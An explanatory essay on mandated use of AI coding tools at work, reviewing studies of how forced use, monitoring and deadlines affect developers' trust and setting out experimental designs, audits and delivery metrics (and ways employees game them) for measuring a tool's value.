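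Cao and colleagues attribute the increase to learning. In the forced group, the workers whose sales rates had improved most during the three weeks increased their use of the algorithm most, and the group also began to give it more of its strong leads. If these workers had only formed a habit, they should have kept using the algorithm whatever their results. In the free group, results weren't linked to later use. Before the experiment, the algorithm's past results for a worker hadn't predicted how much that worker used it.

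Some staff may have come to trust the algorithm because they had to use it during a good month for sales. In their appendices, Cao and colleagues report that average sales rates rose by about 1.6 percentage points during the experiment in both the forced and the free groups. A forced worker who compared those three weeks with earlier months would have seen an improvement that had little to do with the algorithm. When the researchers compared the two groups directly, forced use changed the sales rate by only 0.3 points (95% interval −0.7 to +1.3).

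Their new opinion was probably still closer to the truth. According to CUHK Business School's *Can force adoption solve AI resistance?*, the algorithm did about as well as people and saved them considerable effort. But the same process could raise trust in a poor tool that a firm happened to introduce when business was improving.

### Why a coding quota may teach less

Cao told CUHK Business School that the team had originally wanted only to "obtain a fair performance evaluation of the AI tool". A firm can get such an evaluation by randomly assigning a short requirement to use the tool. When the requirement ends, the firm can also see whether people who now know the tool choose to keep using it.

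Under an open-ended quota, people have to keep using the tool, so their continued use doesn't show whether they have come to trust it. They can also usually choose which tasks to use AI for. A sceptical developer can meet the quota with trivial questions and never find out how the tool handles serious work. The sales staff did much the same when they gave the algorithm mostly weak leads.

The sales staff had unusually clear feedback as well. Each had typically made about six bookings a day, and the researchers counted a sale if the customer bought within 17 days. Faults in code can take much longer to appear. If a coding tool saves an hour on every task, but one task in ten contains a fault that surfaces six months later and takes 15 hours to repair, the firm loses an average of half an hour per task. After a three-week trial, however, the developer has seen the savings and none of the repairs,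 so compulsory use would have raised trust in a tool that loses the firm time.

Requiring developers to use the tool for longer would help only if they eventually learn that it caused the faults. In many firms someone else repairs the faults, so the developers may not find out.

The matching algorithm also did one job at the press of a button, so staff had little to learn except how well it worked. A coding agent's results depend on the task and how the developer describes it, and what developers learned last month may no longer apply to a new model. For coding tools, the experiment is therefore better evidence for trying a tool on a fair sample of work than for any particular length of trial.

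### Deadlines and the time to learn

Developers also need time to find out where a tool fails. In *Maybe We Need Some More Examples*, Miller, Choudhuri and colleagues (2025) interviewed 27 pairs of developers at a large multinational software company that strongly promoted AI. Each pair were teammates who shared a manager, job level and main programming language but differed in how often they used GitHub Copilot. Over two months, the median frequent user used it on 33 days and the median infrequent user on 5.5. The researchers interviewed the infrequent user in each pair first, and could then ask the frequent user how they had dealt with the same obstacles.

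Many developers said managers expected more output from them because they had AI tools, but deadlines left them little time to learn to use the tools well. One called it a "chicken or egg problem", because better prompts might save time but learning to write them takes time. Another tried the tool a few times, got discouraged, and went back to familiar methods to get the work done. Miller and colleagues call this the "productivity pressure paradox", in which pressure for immediate gains prevents developers from doing the learning that would produce those gains.

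One developer let an agent change about 15 files, found errors when compiling the code, and gave up on the approach. A teammate had also struggled with prompts, but learned to "tell a short story" about the goal and the attempts so far. The developer who gave up had seen the tool fail once but hadn't learned to predict when it would fail again.

Miller and colleagues did not study quotas, but a quota could make this problem worse, because a developer who has to keep using the tool can't return to the old method. If the deadline also leaves no time to experiment or check, a developer who would otherwise have stopped using the tool (disuse) may instead accept code they don't trust (misuse).

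The interviews don't establish that pressure causes either outcome, as the researchers acknowledge. They didn't measure trust or output, Copilot records missed other AI tools, and the company's enthusiasm for AI may have influenced what people said. The pairing also makes the paradox harder to test, because teammates with the same manager presumably faced similar expectations. Yet one used Copilot about six times as often as the other, so pressure can't be the whole explanation. One frequent user had set aside a day to learn the tool. A better test would compare similar teams with different deadlines, or give some teams protected learning time and others none.

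### Whether trust grows with practice

*Dear Diary* (Butler, Suh and colleagues, 2024) tested how three weeks of use changed engineers' opinions of Copilot. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, recruited engineers at a large software company where the tool was available but not yet widespread. They randomly assigned engineers new to Copilot either to start using it or to continue without AI coding tools, and asked them to keep a daily diary. A third group already used Copilot.

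Of the 228 engineers who took the opening survey, 106 followed their instructions, completed at least one diary and answered the final survey. They were 35 new users, 29 non-users and 42 existing users. The new users rated several statements before and after the three weeks, and higher scores meant stronger agreement.

| New users' view | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I like using AI coding tools | 2.72 | 3.61 |
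| AI coding tools are useful | 2.93 | 3.51 |
| AI coding tools generate correct code | 2.71 | 3.00 |

The first two increases were statistically significant and the third narrowly missed significance, but the new users' trust in the tools did not change significantly. Similarly, in the opening survey, 86% of people with Copilot experience thought AI coding tools were useful, compared with 44% of the others, but only about 20% of each group trusted the code. Engineers also wrote in their diaries about code that looked correct but wasn't, which gives them good reason to check a tool's work even if they like the tool.

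The study is weaker evidence about opinions than its random assignment suggests. Butler and colleagues tested whether each group's opinions changed over time, but not whether new users' opinions changed more than non-users'. That comparison matters because both groups became more confident that they had unique technical skills, by almost the same amount, although only one had started using Copilot. Whatever caused that change may have affected other answers too.

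About a quarter of those assigned to use Copilot said they never had, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis. The 35 new users who remained may have been the keener ones, and a group that small could have been too few to reveal a modest change in trust. Even if average trust stayed the same, people may have become better calibrated, for instance by trusting Copilot more with documentation and less with debugging.

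Shah and colleagues surveyed 71 students on an advanced software engineering course before a lecture on Copilot, at the end of it, and after a ten-day project in which they used Copilot to add a feature to a program of about 23,500 lines. The students' average trust in Copilot rose over the study, though after the project they stressed that it needed a competent programmer to check or correct its work.

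Using Copilot was part of the students' coursework, so their situation was closer to a mandate than in most studies. But the study had no comparison group, and the instructor gave demonstrations during the lecture, which may themselves have raised trust. The students also had a newer version of Copilot than the engineers in the diary study. Neither study compared people's trust with how often the tool was right, so a rise in trust could mean that people had become better at judging its reliability or merely less careful.

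### Being watched while using AI

A mandate usually comes with monitoring, which can change how much people rely on AI even if their trust in it stays the same. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 American freelancers on Upwork to sort blurred images into 16 categories. They chose a category for each of 50 images, then saw an AI model's recommendation and could switch to it. Almog told everyone that the AI was right 85% of the time.

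A human resources specialist would score the workers, and a higher score improved their chance of a second job at double the pay. The specialist saw how accurate each worker's final answers were and, for some workers, also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

Workers whose use of AI was visible switched to the AI's answer in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% for the others. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%, because they rejected good advice without getting better at choosing which advice to take. They knew the specialist evaluating them had been told to judge only how accurate they would be in a second round of the same task, with the same AI help. Telling them that the specialist had heard about their good record didn't remove the effect.

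Almog's evidence suggests that the workers feared appearing to lack confidence in their own judgment. The fear had some basis, since rehired workers who later rated other people's results penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer. Almog found a similar reluctance in a companion experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), in which being seen to use AI had no effect on pay or reputation.

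Almog's model also covers the opposite case, in which evaluators reward reliance. Let κ be the probability that the AI's recommendation is correct. A worker who cares only about accuracy should switch whenever their confidence in their own answer is below κ. If evaluators penalise reliance by an amount λ, measured in units of accuracy, the worker switches only when their confidence is below:

κ − λ

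When κ is 0.85 and λ is 0.05, the cut-off is 0.80, so a worker who is 82% sure keeps their own answer even though the AI's is more likely to be right. A quota that rewards reliance makes λ negative. If λ is −0.10, the cut-off rises to 0.95, and a worker who is 90% sure switches to the AI's answer despite having the better chance of being right.

If workers already feel embarrassed about relying on AI, a mild reward could cancel the embarrassment and move the cut-off back towards 0.85. The experiment didn't test rewards, but its workers clearly relied on the AI too little. If they had accepted every recommendation, they would have been right about 85% of the time, more often than they were even when nobody could see their choices. A rule to accept everything would therefore have helped in this task, but a software firm rarely has such a clear accuracy figure for its coding tools.

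Developers under a mandate may feel pressure to use AI, because managers can see on a dashboard who uses it too little, and pressure not to depend on it, because colleagues may think less of those who do. A developer could satisfy both groups by running many queries and ignoring most of the answers. The log would then show heavy use even though the developer relied on AI very little.

### Why people use tools they don't fully trust

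Surveys find that many developers use AI tools but have limited trust in them. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 79% of respondents to the company's annual survey used AI tools in 2025, up from 44% in 2023. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* reports that the share who trusted the accuracy of AI-generated code fell from 43% in 2024 to 33% in 2025.

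Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents who used coding assistants or agents used them daily. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) records 14,304 responses to a new question about trust.

| When respondents trust AI output | Share |
|---|---|
| When they can easily verify it | 48% |
| For many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16% |
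| For low-risk work tasks only | 16% |
| Not for most work tasks | 12% |
| For many tasks, including important work decisions | 7% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI tools | 1% |

Stack Overflow gets a figure of 87% by adding up the answers that express some trust in AI, and calls this "a huge increase from 31% last year". The two figures aren't comparable, because the new answer options include trusting AI under certain conditions. Someone who trusts code only after checking it counts towards the 87%, but might reasonably have said in 2025 that they didn't trust AI's accuracy. Trust may well have risen as the tools improved, but we can't tell how much from this comparison. The respondents also aren't a random sample of developers, as Our World in Data points out.

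DORA's 2025 research found that 90% of developers used AI at work, according to Sev's (2026) summary in *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there*. About 30% told DORA that they had little or no trust in AI output. If both figures come from the same sample, at least about 20% of developers use AI despite having little or no trust in its output, because non-users make up only 10%.

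Some of these people may use AI because their employer requires it. Others may have good reason to be cautious, since a tool that is usually right can still make expensive mistakes. And a tool can be useful even if it is often wrong. Suppose a function takes 15 minutes to write by hand, while prompting the tool and checking its answer takes 3 minutes. If the answer is wrong 40% of the time and the developer then writes the function by hand, the average time is:

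3 + 0.4 × 15 = 9 minutes

The tool saves six minutes per function, even though the developer is right not to trust any answer before checking it. The saving depends on the check being quick and catching every error. Developers seem to consider this when choosing which tasks to use AI for. Stack Overflow reports that 67% of those who develop with AI use it to generate code in areas they know, but only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems.

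These explanations can all be true of the same developer, so a firm needs different data to test each one. It could estimate how much use is due to compulsion by lifting the requirement for a while and seeing which uses continue. It could check whether low trust is justified by having independent reviewers assess a sample of AI suggestions, including ones that developers rejected. Well-calibrated developers would have rejected most of the faulty suggestions and few of the good ones, and would have checked most carefully on the kinds of task where the tool fails most often. The firm also needs to know the total time each task takes, including prompting, checking and later repairs, to judge whether the tool is useful despite its errors.

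Survey organisations could ask developers whether their employer requires them to use AI, then compare trust between daily users who are required to use it and those who choose to. Lower trust among the required users could mean that the requirement had reduced it, but the gap could also appear without anyone changing their mind. People who distrust AI tend not to use it daily unless someone makes them, so a mandate would turn more of them into daily users and lower daily users' average trust.

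## How to measure a tool's value where its use is required

A firm that keeps its mandate can still learn a good deal about the tool if it temporarily treats some randomly chosen people differently. It can do this in four ways.

| Design | Question it answers | Main assumption | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start dates | What the mandate changes in its first months | Teams still waiting are unaffected by those that have started | Too few teams, or teams that share staff |
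| Random terms | Which version of the mandate works best | The groups differ only in their terms | People can't or don't follow the terms they were given |
| Short periods without the tool | What the firm would lose by withdrawing the tool now | Work doesn't move from one period to another | Staff put off the tasks that suit AI |
| Fixed tasks | How much the tool helps with those tasks | The tasks resemble the firm's real work | Someone picks tasks that flatter the tool |

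### Teams that start on different dates

Large firms often introduce software in stages, and they can choose the order at random. If managers choose the order, they will probably start with the keenest teams. The electronics manufacturer in the study by Cui and colleagues introduced Copilot in a random order. *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work*, a Congressional Research Service briefing, describes another staggered rollout, in which some customer service agents received an AI tool before others so that researchers could compare them.

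Suppose a firm with 40 teams of eight developers introduces a new coding agent and requires everyone to use it every week. It picks 20 teams at random to start in January. The other 20 get both the agent and the requirement in April. The outcome is the number of customer requests each team completes in a quarter that the customer accepts.

| Average requests completed per team | October to December | January to March |
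|---|---|---|
| Teams starting in January | 30 | 36 |
| Teams starting in April | 30 | 33 |

The January teams gained six requests and the April teams gained three, so the estimated effect is three requests per team, or 10% of the usual 30. To judge whether this could be chance, the firm needs to know how much teams normally differ. If the standard deviation between teams is 9 requests, the standard error of a comparison between two groups of 20 is:

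9 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 2.8

The firm can reduce this by taking account of each team's earlier output. If output in one quarter has a correlation of 0.7 with output in the next, the standard error falls to:

2.8 × √(1 − 0.7²) ≈ 2.0

The 95% interval for the gain then runs from about −1 to +7 requests, so the tool may have had no effect or raised output by almost a quarter. As a rule of thumb, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect 2.8 times its standard error, which here is about 5.7 requests, or 19%. A 10% gain could easily pay for the agent, but the firm would need roughly 145 teams to detect it reliably.

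Hiring more developers into the same teams would help much less than adding teams, because teammates share a manager, a codebase and deadlines. If N developers work in teams of m, and the correlation between teammates' output is ρ, they provide about as much information as this many unrelated developers:

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.2 within teams, the firm's 320 developers provide about as much information as 133 independent ones. Doubling the size of every team raises that number only to 160, while doubling the number of teams raises it to 267.

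Few firms have 145 teams, but the largest have far more. Amazon Science's *Measuring the effectiveness of software development tools and practices* describes data on thousands of small teams over five years. With 4,000 teams that varied as much as those in the example, Amazon could detect an effect of about 2%.

The estimate also depends on the agent not affecting the April teams before April. Extra code can overload reviewers, as it did at the company that He and colleagues studied, and reviewers often serve several teams. Suppose the agent lets each January team complete three more requests, but the extra code slows a shared review queue, so each April team completes two fewer. The experiment shows a gap of five requests per team, which suggests that all 40 teams together would gain 200, but the firm has gained only 20 so far. The experiment can also underestimate the gain if April teams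 start using the agent early through colleagues' accounts.

If some teams share reviewers, the firm could assign those teams as a group to the same side of the comparison. If its 40 teams form 10 groups, and outcomes for teams in the same group have a correlation of 0.2, the smallest detectable effect rises from 19% to about 24%. Even 24% is optimistic, because with five groups on each side, one unusual group can determine the result.

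This experiment measures the agent and the rule together. If the April teams already had the agent and were waiting only for the rule, the firm would learn what the rule adds, but much less about the agent. Suppose the rule raised the share of developers using the agent from 60% to 90%. Dividing by that 30-point gap, as in the instrument formula, would raise the smallest detectable effect from 19% to 63%. Any extra effort caused by the rule would still inflate the result.

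The comparison ends once the April teams start using the tool, so it would miss faults that take six months to appear. A firm whose mandate already covers everyone cannot run this comparison on its current tool, though it could randomise the start dates for the next one.

### Different terms for different groups

If everyone must have the tool, a firm can still vary what it requires of them. It could randomly assign each team a quota of 200 queries, a few documented attempts at real tasks, or a day set aside for learning. Comparing the teams would show which requirement to keep, though not how the tool compares with no tool. MedTech learned less from cutting its quota because it did so for everyone at once.

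One field experiment tested mandatory use of a generative AI tool among employees who market to customers through channels their company controls. It randomly assigned 127 eligible employees to mandatory use or a comparison group, and 122 provided usable data. The mandate increased how much employees used the tool, how much of its output they adopted, and the share of customers they converted. These effects were strong at first and then weakened, so a firm that ran a similar trial for a few weeks might overestimate the effects over a year.

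Customer conversions are harder to fake than queries, so this is better evidence of a real benefit than MedTech's correlations. But employees under the mandate may also have tried harder because they knew the company was monitoring them.

The mandate mainly affected moderate levels of use, with little effect at the bottom or top. The padding model predicts this pattern when penalties are weak, because heavy users already use the tool enough to comply and the lightest users don't bother. The same pattern would appear if moderate users needed only a small push to find the tool useful, so it doesn't show that they were padding.

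Performance improved only when employees rated the quality of the AI's output above a moderate threshold. By the trial's estimate, heavier use also accounted for about 60% of the indirect effect on conversions. The evidence for both findings is weaker than for the main result, because the mandate was randomly assigned but people's use of the tool and opinion of it were not. Employees who were already selling well may have used the tool more and rated its output higher.

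Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, gave people the same tool with different instructions. The 388 participants worked for the clothing retailer Gap, and all had Microsoft Copilot, an assistant for office work. The researchers formed 194 pairs and gave each pair 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for using AI in their part of the business. Half the pairs had to meet by video, talk the plan through, and then ask Copilot to write a draft from the transcript. The others could use Copilot however they liked.

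| | Free choice | Set procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that produced a plan | 93 of 97 | 71 of 97 |
| Average score out of 22 | 15.6 | 10.7 |
| Average length in words | 740 | 454 |
| Copilot's helpfulness, rated out of 5 | 3.84 | 3.77 |

The pairs with the set procedure did much worse than the other pairs, yet rated Copilot almost as helpful. A firm that only surveyed its staff would have missed the difference in performance.

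The size of the gap is less certain. An AI model graded the plans and tended to score longer ones higher, and adjusting for length cut the gap from 5.0 points to 3.3. Many pairs couldn't connect by video or didn't use Copilot jointly, so the gap reflects both the procedure's own faults and the difficulty of following it. A firm that imposed the procedure would face those difficulties too, but might be able to fix them.

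The free-choice pairs also all worked in the morning, and the others all in the afternoon. Farach and colleagues calculate that the gap is about three times the largest time-of-day effects in psychological research. That makes tiredness an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a network fault or a badly run session that afternoon. A firm copying the experiment should include both versions in every session.

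The afternoon group had training that presented Copilot as a "thought partner", while the morning group had ordinary training in its features. Each person then wrote a document alone. Of those who handed one in, 77% of the afternoon group got full marks, compared with 62% of the morning group. But only 87 of the 194 people in the afternoon group handed in a document, compared with 123 of 194 in the morning group. Of everyone assigned to each group, 35% in the afternoon and 39% in the morning got full marks, so the afternoon group's apparent advantage disappears.

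### Short periods without the tool

In a METR trial, volunteers avoided tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One of several alternatives METR has listed is to run shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly at higher pay, so that more people comply. An employer could adapt this by choosing random weeks in which a developer works without AI. The firm would pay the developer a bonus for those weeks and exclude those weeks from any quota or output target. Without that exemption, developers would have reason to use AI secretly or work late to protect their numbers, and either would make the tool look less useful.

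This design can be fairly precise because it compares each developer with the same developer in other weeks. Suppose 100 developers each spend two weeks out of twelve without AI, and their weekly output typically varies by 50% around their own average. If the weeks are otherwise unrelated, the standard error is:

50% × √(1/200 + 1/1,000) ≈ 3.9%

The smallest detectable effect is about 11%, compared with 19% for the 40 teams. If the tool raises output by 20%, the experiment reduces these developers' output for the quarter by less than 3%, and the bonuses are an additional cost.

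People may rearrange their work around the weeks without AI, which would distort the comparison. Suppose a developer completes 12 tasks a week with AI and would complete 10 without it. The developer knows that next week will be without AI, so they fill it with meetings and postpone two tasks until the week after. The firm then records 8 tasks without AI and 14 with it, and the tool appears to raise output by 75% instead of 20%.

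The firm can limit how much work staff postpone until a break from the tool ends by agreeing the list of tasks before it draws the weeks without the tool, and by announcing the draw late. It could also ignore the week after each break, though it would then lose some data. Longer breaks leave less room for postponement but are harder on staff, particularly if they have to maintain code that an agent wrote and they have never studied.

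METR also considers assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI throughout an experiment. This design stops developers from picking between tasks, but it gives those who like AI more reason to avoid the experiment and is worse at detecting effects. Unlike METR, an employer can require participation, but it can't easily stop someone from using AI on their own phone.

### Fixed tasks

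A firm can avoid disrupting ordinary work by setting the same tasks for everyone and randomly deciding who uses AI, an option METR also lists. *Echoes of AI* (2025) reviews several such experiments, including a well-known one in which 95 freelancers wrote a small web server. Another found an average speed-up of 21%, which was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for developers' skill and familiarity with the task. Even when everyone does the same task, differences between people can outweigh the tool's effect, so it helps to have each person do some tasks with AI and others without.

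Demirer told MIT Sloan that an experiment with set tasks is "an artificial setting". A firm can make it less artificial by drawing tasks at random from its own recent work. Suppose maintenance takes 70% of developers' time and new features take 30%. If AI saves 10% of the time on maintenance and 40% on new features, it saves 19% overall. A firm that tested only new features would overestimate the saving at 40%.

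Tasks also need room for better and worse answers. In the Gap experiment, 68% of the documents that people wrote alone received full marks, so it was hard to tell from the scores whether one group had done better. Human graders gave lower marks and used more of the scale. But if they know who used AI, their opinion of AI may affect the marks.

A fixed task doesn't measure how people choose their work or what happens to the code afterwards. Fixed tasks are most useful for comparing tools or checking a suspiciously large claim. METR's remaining options are records of how people use AI, carefully worded questionnaires alongside time-use studies, and tests of what agents can do alone. These don't require anyone to give up AI, but they also don't directly show what the same people would have achieved without it.

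### Keeping measurement away from appraisals

A developer who thinks low use will harm their chance of promotion has a reason to inflate the count in any of these experiments. In a memo to Amazon engineers, Terkowitz called token use, tool adoption and counts of code changes "deeply flawed" measures. But Tilo (2026), in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*, notes that Terkowitz still considered them appropriate, if used with judgement, when engineers think about their careers, because they had correlated well with the results that matter. That correlation may not last if engineers take the memo as advice to raise their numbers.

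The memo told managers to find out why teams at the 10th percentile of AI adoption weren't using AI effectively, and to check whether heavy use at the 90th had produced matching gains in delivery. Both are sensible places to look for explanations, but some teams will always be in the bottom tenth, however much everyone uses AI, so a team that wants to avoid a manager's questions has to keep up with the others. The memo also told engineers that if AI doesn't help their work, that is a finding, not a failing, and they should document the reasons. Those documents could be some of the best evidence Amazon collects if engineers believe the assurance, but the memo doesn't say whether formal reviews use the metrics.

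A firm that enforces a quota has to check whether people meet it, but managers don't need the full logs for that. They could receive only a yes or no for each person, while a separate group keeps the detailed records and reports results by team. Amazon Science gives a similar reason for measuring code reviews by team, saying it stops managers from using the figure to judge individual engineers. Amazon's Ring business, by contrast, asks candidates for promotion about their use of AI.

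The firm should also choose its outcomes before the mandate begins. If it tests 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% level, a useless tool has a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* recommends considering the evaluation as early as possible when designing a project. The Treasury's main evaluation guide now also recommends registering the plan in advance, according to Civil Service World's *Treasury publishes ‘significantly revised’ Magenta Book*. The Gap experiment was not registered in advance, and Farach and colleagues saw how many people had got full marks before choosing to count them.

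Most firms will survey their staff whatever else they do. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* cites a review which found that studies most often measured developers' productivity with satisfaction surveys. An outside organisation, preferably not the tool's vendor, should send the invitations, keep the names and withhold results for small groups. It could also question people who have just spent a week without AI. They may still misjudge the difference, but they would have a recent comparison.

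### Auditing changes that nobody reported

Even with protected reporting, a firm hears only about faults that someone has noticed. To find others, it can have engineers examine a random sample of the changes that reached customers. These engineers should have no adoption target and, where possible, shouldn't know whether AI wrote the code.

Suppose a firm ships 12,000 changes in a quarter and audits 200 of them, which takes 200 hours at an hour per change. The auditors find serious faults in 10, or 5%, which implies about 600 faulty changes in the quarter. Because the sample is small, the true number could be anywhere from about 290 to 1,080. If the firm has only 60 faults on record, it is clearly missing most of them.

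An audit is much less useful for showing whether AI-assisted changes are worse than others. The firm would need to examine more than 1,000 changes of each kind to reliably distinguish a fault rate of 5% from one of 8%, and under a strict mandate it may not have 1,000 changes made without AI. It could instead use work from the randomised weeks without AI, or from teams that haven't started using AI yet. That comparison would be fairer, but collecting enough changes would take a long time.

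Auditors also miss problems. The firm can estimate how many by having two people examine some of the same changes separately, and it can recheck the sample six months later to see which changes caused trouble or were hard to modify.

### Measures of delivery and how to game them

The "normalised deployments" that replaced Amazon's leaderboard cover only AI-assisted code that ships, according to the Miami Herald's *Amazon joins Microsoft in sending AI message to employees*. Amazon Science uses a similarly named measure, deployments per developer per week, and records AI use separately.

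If a firm counts only AI-assisted deployments, a developer can game the measure by writing a change by hand and having an agent rename one variable. Counting all deployments removes the incentive to do this and also lets the firm compare teams that use AI more with those that use it less.

Amazon uses deployments to calculate its "cost to serve software", the cost of developing software divided by the number of units that reach customers. AWS's *Quantifying the Impact of Developer Experience* reports that this cost fell by 15.9% in 2024, while weekly deployments per developer rose by 18.3%. If Amazon's spending per developer had stayed the same, the extra deployments alone would have cut the cost per deployment by 15.5% (1 − 1/1.183). The rise in deployments could therefore account for almost all of the reported saving, and the value of that saving depends on whether the average deployment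 was still worth as much.

A team that costs $40,000 a week and makes 20 deployments spends $2,000 on each. If it ships the same work in 40 smaller deployments, the cost of each halves, but the work still costs $40,000. The change may still be good practice, because smaller deployments are often safer and easier to reverse.

AWS says it always pairs the cost measure with "tension metrics" to check that savings don't harm things like security or resilience. This works well if the paired measures are independent of the cost measure. But AWS also reports that incident-related tickets per deployment have fallen by 32.5% since 2022, and splitting deployments lowers that figure too. If the team in the example has four such tickets a week, splitting its deployments cuts the rate from 0.2 to 0.1 per deployment, while customers have just as many problems. Tickets per customer would be harder to improve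 by splitting work.

Amazon Science also found that teams whose on-call engineers received more emergency alerts had a lower cost per deployment, because an alert can lead to a deployment. A team can therefore look more efficient by shipping faults and then repairing them. Amazon Science acknowledges that such work may not be the most useful to customers in the long term.

AWS also uses different units of delivery, counting deployments for some teams and completed pull requests for others. That makes sense for software built in different ways, but a firm should set each team's unit before an experiment starts so that the team can't switch to whichever unit makes it look better.

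According to *Forget tokens* (Knight, 2026), Colleen Aubrey, a senior vice president at AWS, thinks business leaders care about resolution rates and how fast inventory sells, not tokens. These measures are closer than token counts to what a firm wants from a tool, but staff can raise a resolution rate by closing cases early, and inventory may sell faster because demand has risen. A firm could count a case as resolved only if the customer doesn't come back within 30 days, and use random start dates for the tool to separate its effect from changes in demand.

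It also helps to keep one important outcome free of any target or reward. Suppose a firm rewards deployments but not accepted customer requests. If deployments rise by 40% while accepted requests stay flat for several quarters, the firm should suspect that its teams have mostly learned to deploy more often.
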